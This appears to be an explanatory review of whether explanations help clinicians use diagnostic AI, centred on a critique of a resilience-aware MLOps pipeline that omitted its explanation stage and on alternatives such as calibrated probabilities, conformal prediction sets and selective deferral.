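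Both studies that found a safety benefit were by Cabitza and colleagues, and both changed how the AI gave its advice. In one, 16 doctors saw similar past cases instead of a heat map over the image. Their accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent, and specialists benefited most. In the other, ten doctors saw arguments for and against a diagnosis, much as Tim Miller proposes for evaluative AI. They diagnosed more accurately than with the usual single prediction and were better at judging when to trust the AI. These results are promising, but they come from one research group and 26 participants.

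Ud Din and colleagues call the largest study in their review, by Mertes and colleagues, the strongest evidence for explanations of this type. It randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactual images, LIME or another kind of saliency map. The counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The review acknowledges that the participants were not medical experts but still includes them in its total of 861 clinicians, and the study provides little evidence about doctors.

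Concept-based explanations describe a case in terms doctors already use. Bashir and colleagues developed an AI for fetal ultrasound scans that pointed out anatomical landmarks and commented on image quality. In a study at six hospitals, 46 clinicians judged the explanations useful about three-quarters of the time. For prostate scans, ten radiologists found saliency maps hard to interpret and complained that the maps marked the wrong places, while seven radiologists in another study did better with concepts they could explore interactively. No single experiment compared the two kinds of explanation, so differences between the radiologists, the scans or the AI systems could also have caused this contrast.

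Adding detail to an AI's explanations can make them less useful to clinicians. Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed information about an AI's breast cancer diagnoses, starting with its confidence and then adding the location of the tumour. The clinicians understood the more detailed versions less well than the simplest one, trusted them no more and made less accurate diagnoses with them.

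*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways for a chatbot to present the same reasons to 22 general practitioners. Each doctor diagnosed 40 patients with lung problems such as early cancer, tuberculosis or inflammation, which can look alike on scans. The chatbot suggested a diagnosis and explained it with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or text with the key passages highlighted. In half of the sessions, the researchers made the chatbot give wrong diagnoses more often.

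| Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Average time | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 seconds | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 seconds | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 seconds | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 seconds | 4.17 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. The doctors had only three diagnoses to choose from and were right 95.5 percent of the time even with the less reliable chatbot, so a better explanation could hardly have raised their score. The experiment doesn't rule out that the form of an explanation matters on harder cases. It also can't show whether explanations helped at all, because every doctor received one with every diagnosis.

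The form did affect how quickly the doctors worked. When the chatbot was reliable, they were fastest with the decision tree, at 79 seconds per patient. When it was less reliable, they took 107 seconds with the tree and 91 with the table. Chu and colleagues suggest that doctors check more when they doubt the AI, and that this changes which form suits them best. The doctors trusted highlighted text most and the table least, although they worked slightly faster with the table. Those who preferred highlighted text said it was familiar from other chatbots and kept the full clinical context.

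### What clinicians ask for

Developers can try to find out what clinicians need, rather than compare finished explanations. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* describes a team in Norway that worked for 18 months on an AI for predicting cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by early brain damage. The AI estimates an infant's risk from a three-minute video. Specially trained clinicians make the same assessment by watching how the infant moves, and often can't put into words what they noticed.

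The developers expected to need methods such as SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM. They asked the clinicians what kind of explanation they wanted, but the clinicians had trouble answering such an abstract question. The developers then showed the clinicians unexplained predictions about infants in their care and waited to see what questions they would ask.

For the first infant, the AI predicted a risk of 1 percent, which matched the clinicians' view, and they asked no questions. For the second infant, the AI again predicted 1 percent, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One asked to see what the model had detected in the video, so that she could tell whether its reasoning matched hers.

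The developers also watched three clinicians settle a disagreement about an infant. One clinician replayed a ten-second part of the video several times until her colleagues saw the sign she had noticed. This gave the developers the idea of graphing the predicted risk for every five seconds of video. When the predicted risk for the third infant rose near the end, two clinicians replayed that part and saw a clenched fist. They knew this could be a sign of cerebral palsy but decided that, without other signs, it was probably a coincidence.

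For the eighth infant, the AI predicted a risk of 76 percent, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. One clinician wondered what she had missed. She watched the video again and carried out a further assessment, on which the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

One of the developers concluded, "It is not XAI that has convinced our clinicians, it is just the output." But the graph, like a saliency map, shows the clinicians where to look. It consists of the model's actual predictions for short pieces of video, so unlike a saliency map, it doesn't depend on a second method to approximate what the model did. It also fits how these clinicians already work, replaying a few seconds and judging the movements for themselves.

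The study included only nine infants and three clinicians, and it didn't measure accuracy. The clinicians saw each prediction only after they had decided on treatment. Nobody could yet say who was right about the eighth infant, because specialists usually can't diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence until a child is one or two. The study is good evidence of what these clinicians wanted, but not that the graph improved their decisions.

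Clinicians may prefer explanations that don't protect them from an AI's mistakes. In Bergomi and colleagues' experiment, clinicians preferred SHAP in 58 percent of cases, but they followed the AI 86 percent of the time whichever explanation they saw. Strong and colleagues also describe a qualitative study in intensive care, which raised the concern that staff may become less able to notice and correct an AI's mistakes as it takes over more of the work. A graph that sends clinicians back to the video keeps them involved in the assessment, while an explanation that only persuades them could make them less involved.

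### Why the results differ

The four experiments that compared plain predictions with explained ones in most detail had quite different results:

| Clinicians | Explanation | Order of conditions | Change in accuracy when researchers added explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 radiologists | Heat map | Separate groups | +4.7 points |
| 76 dermatologists | Named features with outlines | Plain predictions first | +2.8 points |
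| 35 neurosurgeons | Saliency map | Plain predictions first | +0.8 points, not significant |
| 31 geneticists | Saliency map and scores for parts of the face | Separate groups | −2.5 points, no clear difference |

The order of conditions doesn't explain the pattern, because both the largest gain and the only loss came from experiments with separate groups. The dermatologists' gain, however, is small enough that it could have come from practice. The neurosurgeons had the same advantage from practice but didn't improve significantly.

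The type of explanation doesn't fully account for the differences either, since the radiologists, neurosurgeons and geneticists all saw some form of saliency map. How much a map helps may depend on the task. A lesion on a chest X-ray is easy to overlook, and a heat map that highlights the right place can prompt a radiologist to look again and judge it. A neurosurgeon grading a brain tumour has usually found the tumour already. A geneticist has to judge how several facial features go together, and a map that highlights the eyes doesn't show what is unusual about them.

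This account fits the finding that explanations help most when people can easily check them, but it has weaknesses. Mammograms also require doctors to find small abnormalities, yet in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' study, heat maps didn't protect radiologists from wrong suggestions. In Rezaeian and colleagues' study, clinicians did worse when the AI showed them where the tumour was. The account was also formed after the results were known, so it needs to be tested on new tasks before anyone can rely on it.

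The accuracy of the AI may matter too. The radiologists' AI did slightly better by itself than the radiologists who saw only its score. The dermatologists' AI had a balanced accuracy of 86.5 percent on the researchers' test images, while dermatologists who saw its plain diagnoses scored 79.9 percent. In both cases, doctors could have improved by following the AI more often. The dermatologists agreed with it in 87.4 percent of the analysed cases with explanations and 85.5 percent of those without, so part of their gain may have come from greater deference rather than better judgement. The geneticists' AI was wrong a third of the time, so they had more mistakes to catch, but explanations made little difference.

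Researchers also disagree about which doctors benefit. Strong and colleagues hypothesize that less experienced clinicians gain more from AI help in general but are also more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Results for explanations are inconsistent. In Cabitza and colleagues' experiment, similar cases helped specialists most. Chanda and colleagues found no relationship between years of experience and the benefit of explanations. In an earlier experiment by the same group, more experienced doctors benefited more, but the researchers measured experience by how often doctors used a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument for examining skin.

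### Routine care and patients

Most of these experiments took place outside the clinic, with cases researchers had selected. Half of the images the dermatologists saw showed melanomas, whereas most moles that dermatologists examine in practice are harmless. The dermatologists also didn't have the patients' histories. A doctor in a clinic might use a patient's history to catch an AI's mistake, or might be too busy to look at the explanation.

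In their review, Ud Din and colleagues found only four studies that tested AI with explanations in clinical work with patients. In one, by Carlile and colleagues, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM heat maps for chest X-rays during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to the review, the physicians didn't change their diagnoses, although the AI was very accurate. They saw the prediction and the heat map together, so the study doesn't show whether they would have acted differently with the prediction alone. In another of the four studies, by Liu and colleagues, AI with explanations improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres.

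None of the 51 studies measured whether explanations made patients healthier, and none followed clinicians long enough to learn whether they get better at using explanations or stop reading them. In Strong and colleagues' review, four of the 26 studies on treatment and planning measured what happened to patients when doctors used AI, recording outcomes such as asthma attacks and deaths from sepsis. But these studies measured the effects of whole systems. To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers would have to compare patients whose doctors saw explained predictions with patients whose doctors saw the same predictions without explanations.

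Such a trial would have to be very large. If explanations reduced wrong decisions from 20 to 19 percent, roughly the average benefit Haag found across all kinds of participants, researchers would need about 25,000 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each doctor handled many of the cases, and more still to detect an effect on patients' health, because many wrong decisions do no lasting harm and others are caught before they do.

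## Leaving the explanation stage out of a resilience pipeline

Developers of medical AI don't have the results of such a trial when they decide whether to include explanations. In *Resilience-aware MLOps for AI-based medical diagnostic system*, Moskalenko and Kharchenko (2024) proposed a way to build and run diagnostic AI that includes a stage for explanations, but they left explanations out of their study. They studied resilience, a system's ability to absorb disturbances, degrade in a controlled way and adapt. A disturbance might be a new scanner whose images differ from those the model learned from, a memory fault that corrupts the model's stored numbers, or a slight change an attacker makes to an image so that the model misreads it.

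### The stages of the pipeline

Machine learning operations (MLOps) is the process of preparing data, training a model, putting it into use and monitoring its performance. Moskalenko and Kharchenko add stages to this process that leave the trained model unchanged, so one team can work on the medical problem while another makes the system resilient.

The first team trains a base model for normal conditions. One of the two base models in the experiments was ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network. It learned to sort skin images from DermaMNIST, a public collection, into seven classes.

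The second team attaches adapters, which are small networks that run alongside the blocks of the base model and adjust their output. To prepare the adapters, a program picks a type of disturbance, such as flipped bits in the model's memory, and generates several versions of it. The adapters adjust to each version in 20 short steps, and the program then changes their starting values so that they will adjust better next time. It tries to make this score as high as possible:

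R = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_T) / (T × P₀)

P₀ is the model's normal accuracy, and P₁ to P_T are its accuracy after each of T steps. If normal accuracy is 80 percent and accuracy over four steps is 60, 70, 74 and 76 percent, R is 280/320, or 0.875. A model scores well if it loses little accuracy at first or recovers it quickly.

The next stage is calibration, which aims to make a model's stated confidence match how often it is right. If the model is 70 percent confident in each of 100 diagnoses, about 70 of them should be correct. Neural networks are often overconfident, so the team compares the model's confidence with its accuracy and fits a correction.

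Once the system is in use, it calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities for each image:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of class i. With seven classes and natural logarithms, H is 0.33 if the model gives one class 94 percent and the others 1 percent each, and 1.95 if it gives all seven the same probability. Moskalenko and Kharchenko suggest setting the alarm threshold so that only 5 percent of a set of altered training or test images exceed it.

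When an image is above the threshold, the system falls back to a prepared mode that is less capable but acceptable, which is called graceful degradation. It gives no diagnosis and defers the case to a person, a more capable model or a default procedure. People also label the 10 percent of images with the highest uncertainty, and the team fine-tunes the adapters on these labels.

The explanation stage was meant to help the person who receives a deferred case. Moskalenko and Kharchenko show it in their diagram but exclude it from further study in one sentence, citing Shen's doubts about whether existing explanation methods are necessary and adequate. Moskalenko, Moskalenko and colleagues exclude the stage in almost the same words from a companion design for devices with little computing power, described in *Resilience-aware MLOps for resource-constrained AI-system*. They also cite Shen, but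 mention only his doubts about adequacy. Neither paper gives any other reason.

### Accuracy and deferral under memory faults

To simulate memory faults, Moskalenko and Kharchenko flipped random bits in some of the network's weights, the numbers it had learned in training. They divided the test images into four parts, one for each test. Test 0 had no faults, Tests 1 and 2 had faults in 10 percent of the weights, and Test 3 had faults in 15 percent. Before each later test, they fine-tuned the system on the most uncertain tenth of the previous test's images. They ran every test 100 times and averaged the results.

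The accuracy measure ACC1 divides the number of correct answers by all cases, so deferred cases count as errors. ACC2 divides the same number by only the cases the system answered. The share of cases the system deferred is therefore 1 − ACC1/ACC2, which gives the third row for each pipeline below.

| Pipeline | | Test 0 | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | ACC1 | 75.1% | 65.2% | 65.9% | 62.3% |
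| | ACC2 | 78.1% | 67.9% | 68.1% | 63.4% |
| | Deferred | 3.8% | 4.0% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| With adapters | ACC1 | 75.0% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.9% |
| | ACC2 | 80.1% | 76.5% | 77.3% | 77.4% |
| | Deferred | 6.4% | 5.6% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| With adapters and calibration | ACC1 | 76.8% | 73.4% | 74.9% | 74.7% |
| | ACC2 | 82.2% | 81.0% | 82.2% | 79.8% |
| | Deferred | 6.6% | 9.4% | 8.9% | 6.4% |

The same calculation doesn't work for the companion paper, which defines ACC1 as accuracy on all test examples.

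Most of the protection came from the adapters, which raised ACC1 by 7 points in Test 1; calibration added another 1.2. Even the full pipeline was far from reliable. For comparison, a program that always answered "mole" would be right about 67 percent of the time, because about two-thirds of the DermaMNIST images show ordinary moles. The results may slightly overstate the benefit of calibration, because the calibration data included altered copies of test images.

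The conventional pipeline deferred the fewest cases in Test 3, when it was least accurate. A damaged model can give wrong answers with high confidence, so nobody is warned. The full pipeline deferred more than three times as many cases in that test, which is some evidence for calibration.

ACC2 is always higher than ACC1, which Moskalenko and Kharchenko take as a sign that the system recognises disturbances it cannot absorb. But ACC2 would be higher even if the system deferred cases at random, because it divides the same number of correct answers by fewer cases. To show that the system defers the right cases, they would have had to report how often the model's own answers to the deferred cases were wrong.

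If the full pipeline handled 1,000 images under the conditions of Test 1, it would defer 94 and answer 906, getting 734 right and 172 wrong. Nobody diagnosed the deferred images in the experiment, so any figure for human accuracy is an assumption. If people got 80 percent of them right, they would add 75 correct diagnoses and bring total accuracy to 80.9 percent. If an explanation raised their accuracy on these images to 83 percent, they would get about three more right, a gain of 0.3 percentage points in total accuracy. Even perfect human accuracy on the deferred images would bring the total to only 82.8 percent, because nobody would review the 172 images the pipeline got wrong.

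### Whether the omission was reasonable

The calculation gives the designers some support. The assumed improvement of three points is generous, since Haag's combined estimate corresponds to about one extra correct decision per 100. Applied only to the deferred images, that would mean one extra correct diagnosis per 1,000 images. A team with limited time might do more good by reducing the 172 errors that raise no alarm.

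It is also unclear what an explanation should explain once the system has deferred. The alarm means that the model's answer is too uncertain to use, and a heat map giving reasons for that answer could make it more persuasive. If faults have corrupted the weights, even a faithful map shows how a damaged network works. Explanations gave the geneticists little or no protection against wrong predictions.

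The time explanations take is a weaker reason for leaving them out. The system would have to show them for only 94 of the 1,000 images, so spending an extra half-minute on each would not add much to a doctor's day.

In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) argue that when a machine hands over control, the operator has to know what the situation is, why she must take over, which problem the system has failed to solve and what she can do about it. They work mainly in aviation, railways and the car industry, where an operator may have only seconds to react. They argue that she doesn't need to understand the model's internal logic, and that explaining it could be counterproductive when she has to act fast.

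An entropy alarm shows a doctor that the model was uncertain, but not whether the cause was a memory fault, a badly lit photograph or a mole that really looks like a melanoma. She might disregard the model in the first case, retake the photograph in the second and order a biopsy in the third. A one-line reason for handing her the case would also be an explanation, though a different kind from the heat maps and feature attributions in most experiments.

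Delseny and colleagues treat medical diagnosis differently from driving and flying. They call explanations "definitively required" when a doctor reviews a model's diagnosis before deciding, because she must understand why the model chose that diagnosis over the others. They offer no experiment to support this, but a doctor reviewing a deferred skin image usually has minutes rather than seconds, so the argument from speed hardly applies to her.

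Moskalenko and Kharchenko didn't test any explanations, so their results can't count against explanations. They also acknowledge that they didn't analyse graceful degradation in detail, and in their experiments a deferral was simply a refusal to answer. Researchers often leave out a component to keep a study manageable, which is a problem only if later designers treat the omission as evidence that the component isn't needed.

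Shen's argument doesn't supply the missing evidence, because it concerns trust in a model, whereas a doctor who receives a deferred image needs help with the image. Moskalenko and Kharchenko themselves write that explanations can help detect disturbances and support an expert who takes over from the AI, and Shen's doubts about trust don't settle whether explanations do either.

Deferred cases are also the ones on which people are most likely to need help. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier papers that point to a dilemma. Bondi and colleagues found that people who saw the model's prediction for a deferred case anchored on it. Banerjee and colleagues object that a model gives no help when it defers, so experts must resolve the hardest cases alone.

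The person's answers also matter for later patients, because the team fine-tunes the adapters on labels for the most uncertain images. The experiment used the labels that came with the image collection, but if doctors in a hospital mislabelled a fifth of these images, the adapters would learn those errors. An explanation that improved the labels would therefore be worth more than the 0.3 points calculated above, and one that led doctors to confirm the model's errors would do more harm.

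In *Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health*, Sáez, Ferri and García-Gómez (2024) want another design for resilient medical AI, in which systems explain their predictions and state how uncertain they are. They describe a 20-year-old student with breathing difficulties whose case an emergency triage system classed as not life-threatening. She died of a blood clot in the lung. She had recently started taking oral contraceptives, which can cause clots, but the system had no record of this. They ask whether the AI should have warned that it was uncertain or requested more information. Either a list of the facts behind the prediction or a warning that important facts were missing might have prompted the dispatcher to ask about medication.

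The two designs take opposite approaches, and neither was tested, since Sáez and colleagues present a research agenda rather than an experiment. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but Sáez and colleagues note that it lets designers choose how to achieve this, so it doesn't settle which approach to use.

### Probabilities and prediction sets

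A doctor who gets no explanation could still use the model's calibrated probabilities to weigh one mistake against another. If she considers a missed melanoma 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, she should order a biopsy whenever the probability of melanoma is above about 2 percent. But in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, showing people the AI's confidence did not significantly change how well they performed with its help.

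She could instead see a prediction set, a list of diagnoses that is likely to include the right one. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a set containing diseases B and D at a confidence level of 95 percent. Conformal prediction, the usual method, can produce such sets in four steps:

1. Collect images with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training.
2. For each image, subtract the model's probability for the correct diagnosis from 1.
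3. Find the value that about 95 percent of these results do not exceed.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability does not exceed that value.

If the value in step 3 is 0.86, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 14 percent. A model that gives melanoma 45 percent, a mole 40 percent and each of the other diagnoses 3 percent would produce the set "melanoma or mole". Over many patients, about 95 percent of the sets will contain the right diagnosis if new cases resemble those from step 1.

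A set of possible labels can include the right one even when the model's first choice is wrong. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) tested models for classifying cancers and found that the sets contained the correct label for 79.7 percent of the samples that the models had misclassified. For one breast cancer patient, the set contained three labels that differed on HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. A doctor who saw this would know to order another test. But the 79.7 percent figure doesn't measure what doctors do with the sets. It also depends partly on the size of the sets, since one that listed every diagnosis would always contain the right one without helping the doctor.

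The guarantee can also fail just when the doctor needs it, because a new scanner or a memory fault makes new cases unlike the earlier ones. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) adds that clinicians may rely on too few calibration cases because the usual guarantee holds for any number. That guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have collected, but the hospital has only one. If the prediction sets are supposed to contain the right answer 90 percent of the time, the true rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 6 to 7 percentage points for 19 cases and about 1 point for 999.

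Rare but serious errors are harder still to rule out. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) used prediction sets to limit severe errors in three medical imaging settings. It could certify a limit of 5 percent for Covid-19 images and for ISIC, a collection of skin images. It could not certify 1 percent in any setting, because there were too few severe cases to do so even if the system had made no errors. In the simplest calculation, ruling out an error rate of 5 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 59 cases without a mistake, and ruling out 1 percent takes 299.

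It is also less clear how a doctor should act on a set than on probabilities, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. Two patients might both get the set "melanoma or mole" even though the model gives melanoma a probability of 80 percent for one and 15 percent for the other. A doctor who sees only the sets can't tell which patient she might want to treat more urgently.

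### Choosing which cases people see

The pipeline defers a case when the model is uncertain, even if a person would find the case even harder. Other systems learn from past decisions whether a person or the model is more likely to be right. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a large experiment by Noti and Chen on predicting whether defendants would break the conditions of their pretrial release. People first gave their own estimate, and the system then showed them the algorithm's risk score only if it predicted that the score would be more accurate. People's predictions were better than when the system always showed the score. Ma and colleagues tried a related system that sometimes withheld its recommendation and showed only the explanation.

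The choice of cases to defer can also affect how well people judge them. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, using a model trained on few examples of collapsed lungs. When the methods deferred about a tenth of all X-rays, they deferred 38 to 48 percent of those showing a collapsed lung.

The researchers then asked 226 people to each classify 150 deferred photographs of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People whose photographs came mostly from one class judged that class less accurately than people who saw an even mixture. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more balanced mixture and began to doubt their correct answers, much as students do when the answer to several exam questions in a row is B. They call this analysis exploratory, and classifying galaxies is very different from making medical decisions. Still, the result is a reason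 to doubt that people's accuracy on deferred cases would stay at 80 percent whatever the system sends them.

For doctors handling deferred cases, the evidence for these substitutes is therefore no better than the evidence for explanations. Noti and Chen's experiment is the most encouraging, but it concerned courts and a single risk score.

### Explanations for developers and investigators

Explanations can also be useful before a system is used on patients. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) used them to prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The system was a neural network that predicted whether an intensive-care patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Its AUROC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic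 regression, the best of the simpler models that people can follow directly.

The team was unsure whether to train the network on patients who had come off the ventilator but needed it again within 48 hours. They trained one version with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two versions disagreed. The version trained with these patients wrongly predicted that he was ready to come off the ventilator. The team then used influence functions, which estimate how the error on one case would change if one training patient counted slightly more. Three of the 15 training patients who worsened the prediction most had needed the ventilator again within 48 hours, and the team dropped all such patients from the training data.

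This was a sensible use of an explanation, but the evidence was thin. The team examined the influences for only one test patient, and overall accuracy differed only slightly between the two versions. They also calculated feature attributions for the chosen network. Sedation and oxygen levels ranked highest, as clinicians would expect, while ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. These results are reassuring, but they don't prove that the network ignores ethnicity, gender and age, since a feature can affect a model's output and still get an attribution of zero. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable for safety assurance but not enough on their own, and that clinical trials will often still be necessary.

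In the resilience pipeline, explanations could help engineers find out why the system has started to defer more cases. Engineers could find flipped bits without explanations, by comparing the weights with a clean copy, but a change in the images is harder to trace. If heat maps that used to highlight the lesion now highlight the edge of the photograph, the engineers would know to check the camera. They would need to choose the explanation method carefully, since guided backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests.

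After an accident, investigators have to establish what went wrong and in what other conditions it could happen again. Delseny and colleagues think explanations may help with both, although they acknowledge that existing methods are not fully reliable and that there is no established way to prove an explanation correct. *Cyber Resilience as an Organizational Outcome in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that explainability could also help organisations adapt to cyber threats, but that researchers have treated it mainly as a technical matter and neglected the people and organisations involved.

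### A test with deferred cases

An experiment could show whether doctors need an explanation when the system defers a case to them. Researchers would run the full pipeline on ordinary clinical photographs instead of DermaMNIST, which shrinks each image to 28 by 28 pixels. They would include some runs with memory faults and some with images from an unfamiliar camera, and keep only the images that the system deferred. For each doctor, they would randomly choose which of these images came with an explanation. The doctor would always see the photograph, the patient's history and the model's calibrated probabilities, so that only the explanation differed. A third condition could replace the explanation with a one-line reason for the deferral.

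The researchers would compare the doctors' diagnoses with biopsy results, separately for images where the model's leading diagnosis was right and images where it was wrong. They would also record how long each decision took. They could then fine-tune a separate copy of the adapters on each condition's labels and test which copy did better on new images.

A study would need about 2,600 decisions in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 80 to 83 percent, and more to allow for differences between doctors and between images. At the deferral rate in Test 1, the pipeline would have to process about 56,000 images to supply two conditions if each deferred image went to only one doctor. But several doctors can diagnose the same image, so far fewer images would be enough.

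If doctors did better with explanations, including on images where the model's leading diagnosis was wrong, the designers should restore the explanation stage. If the results ruled out a gain large enough to justify the extra reading time, the designers could leave explanations out of the handover and keep them for the engineers.
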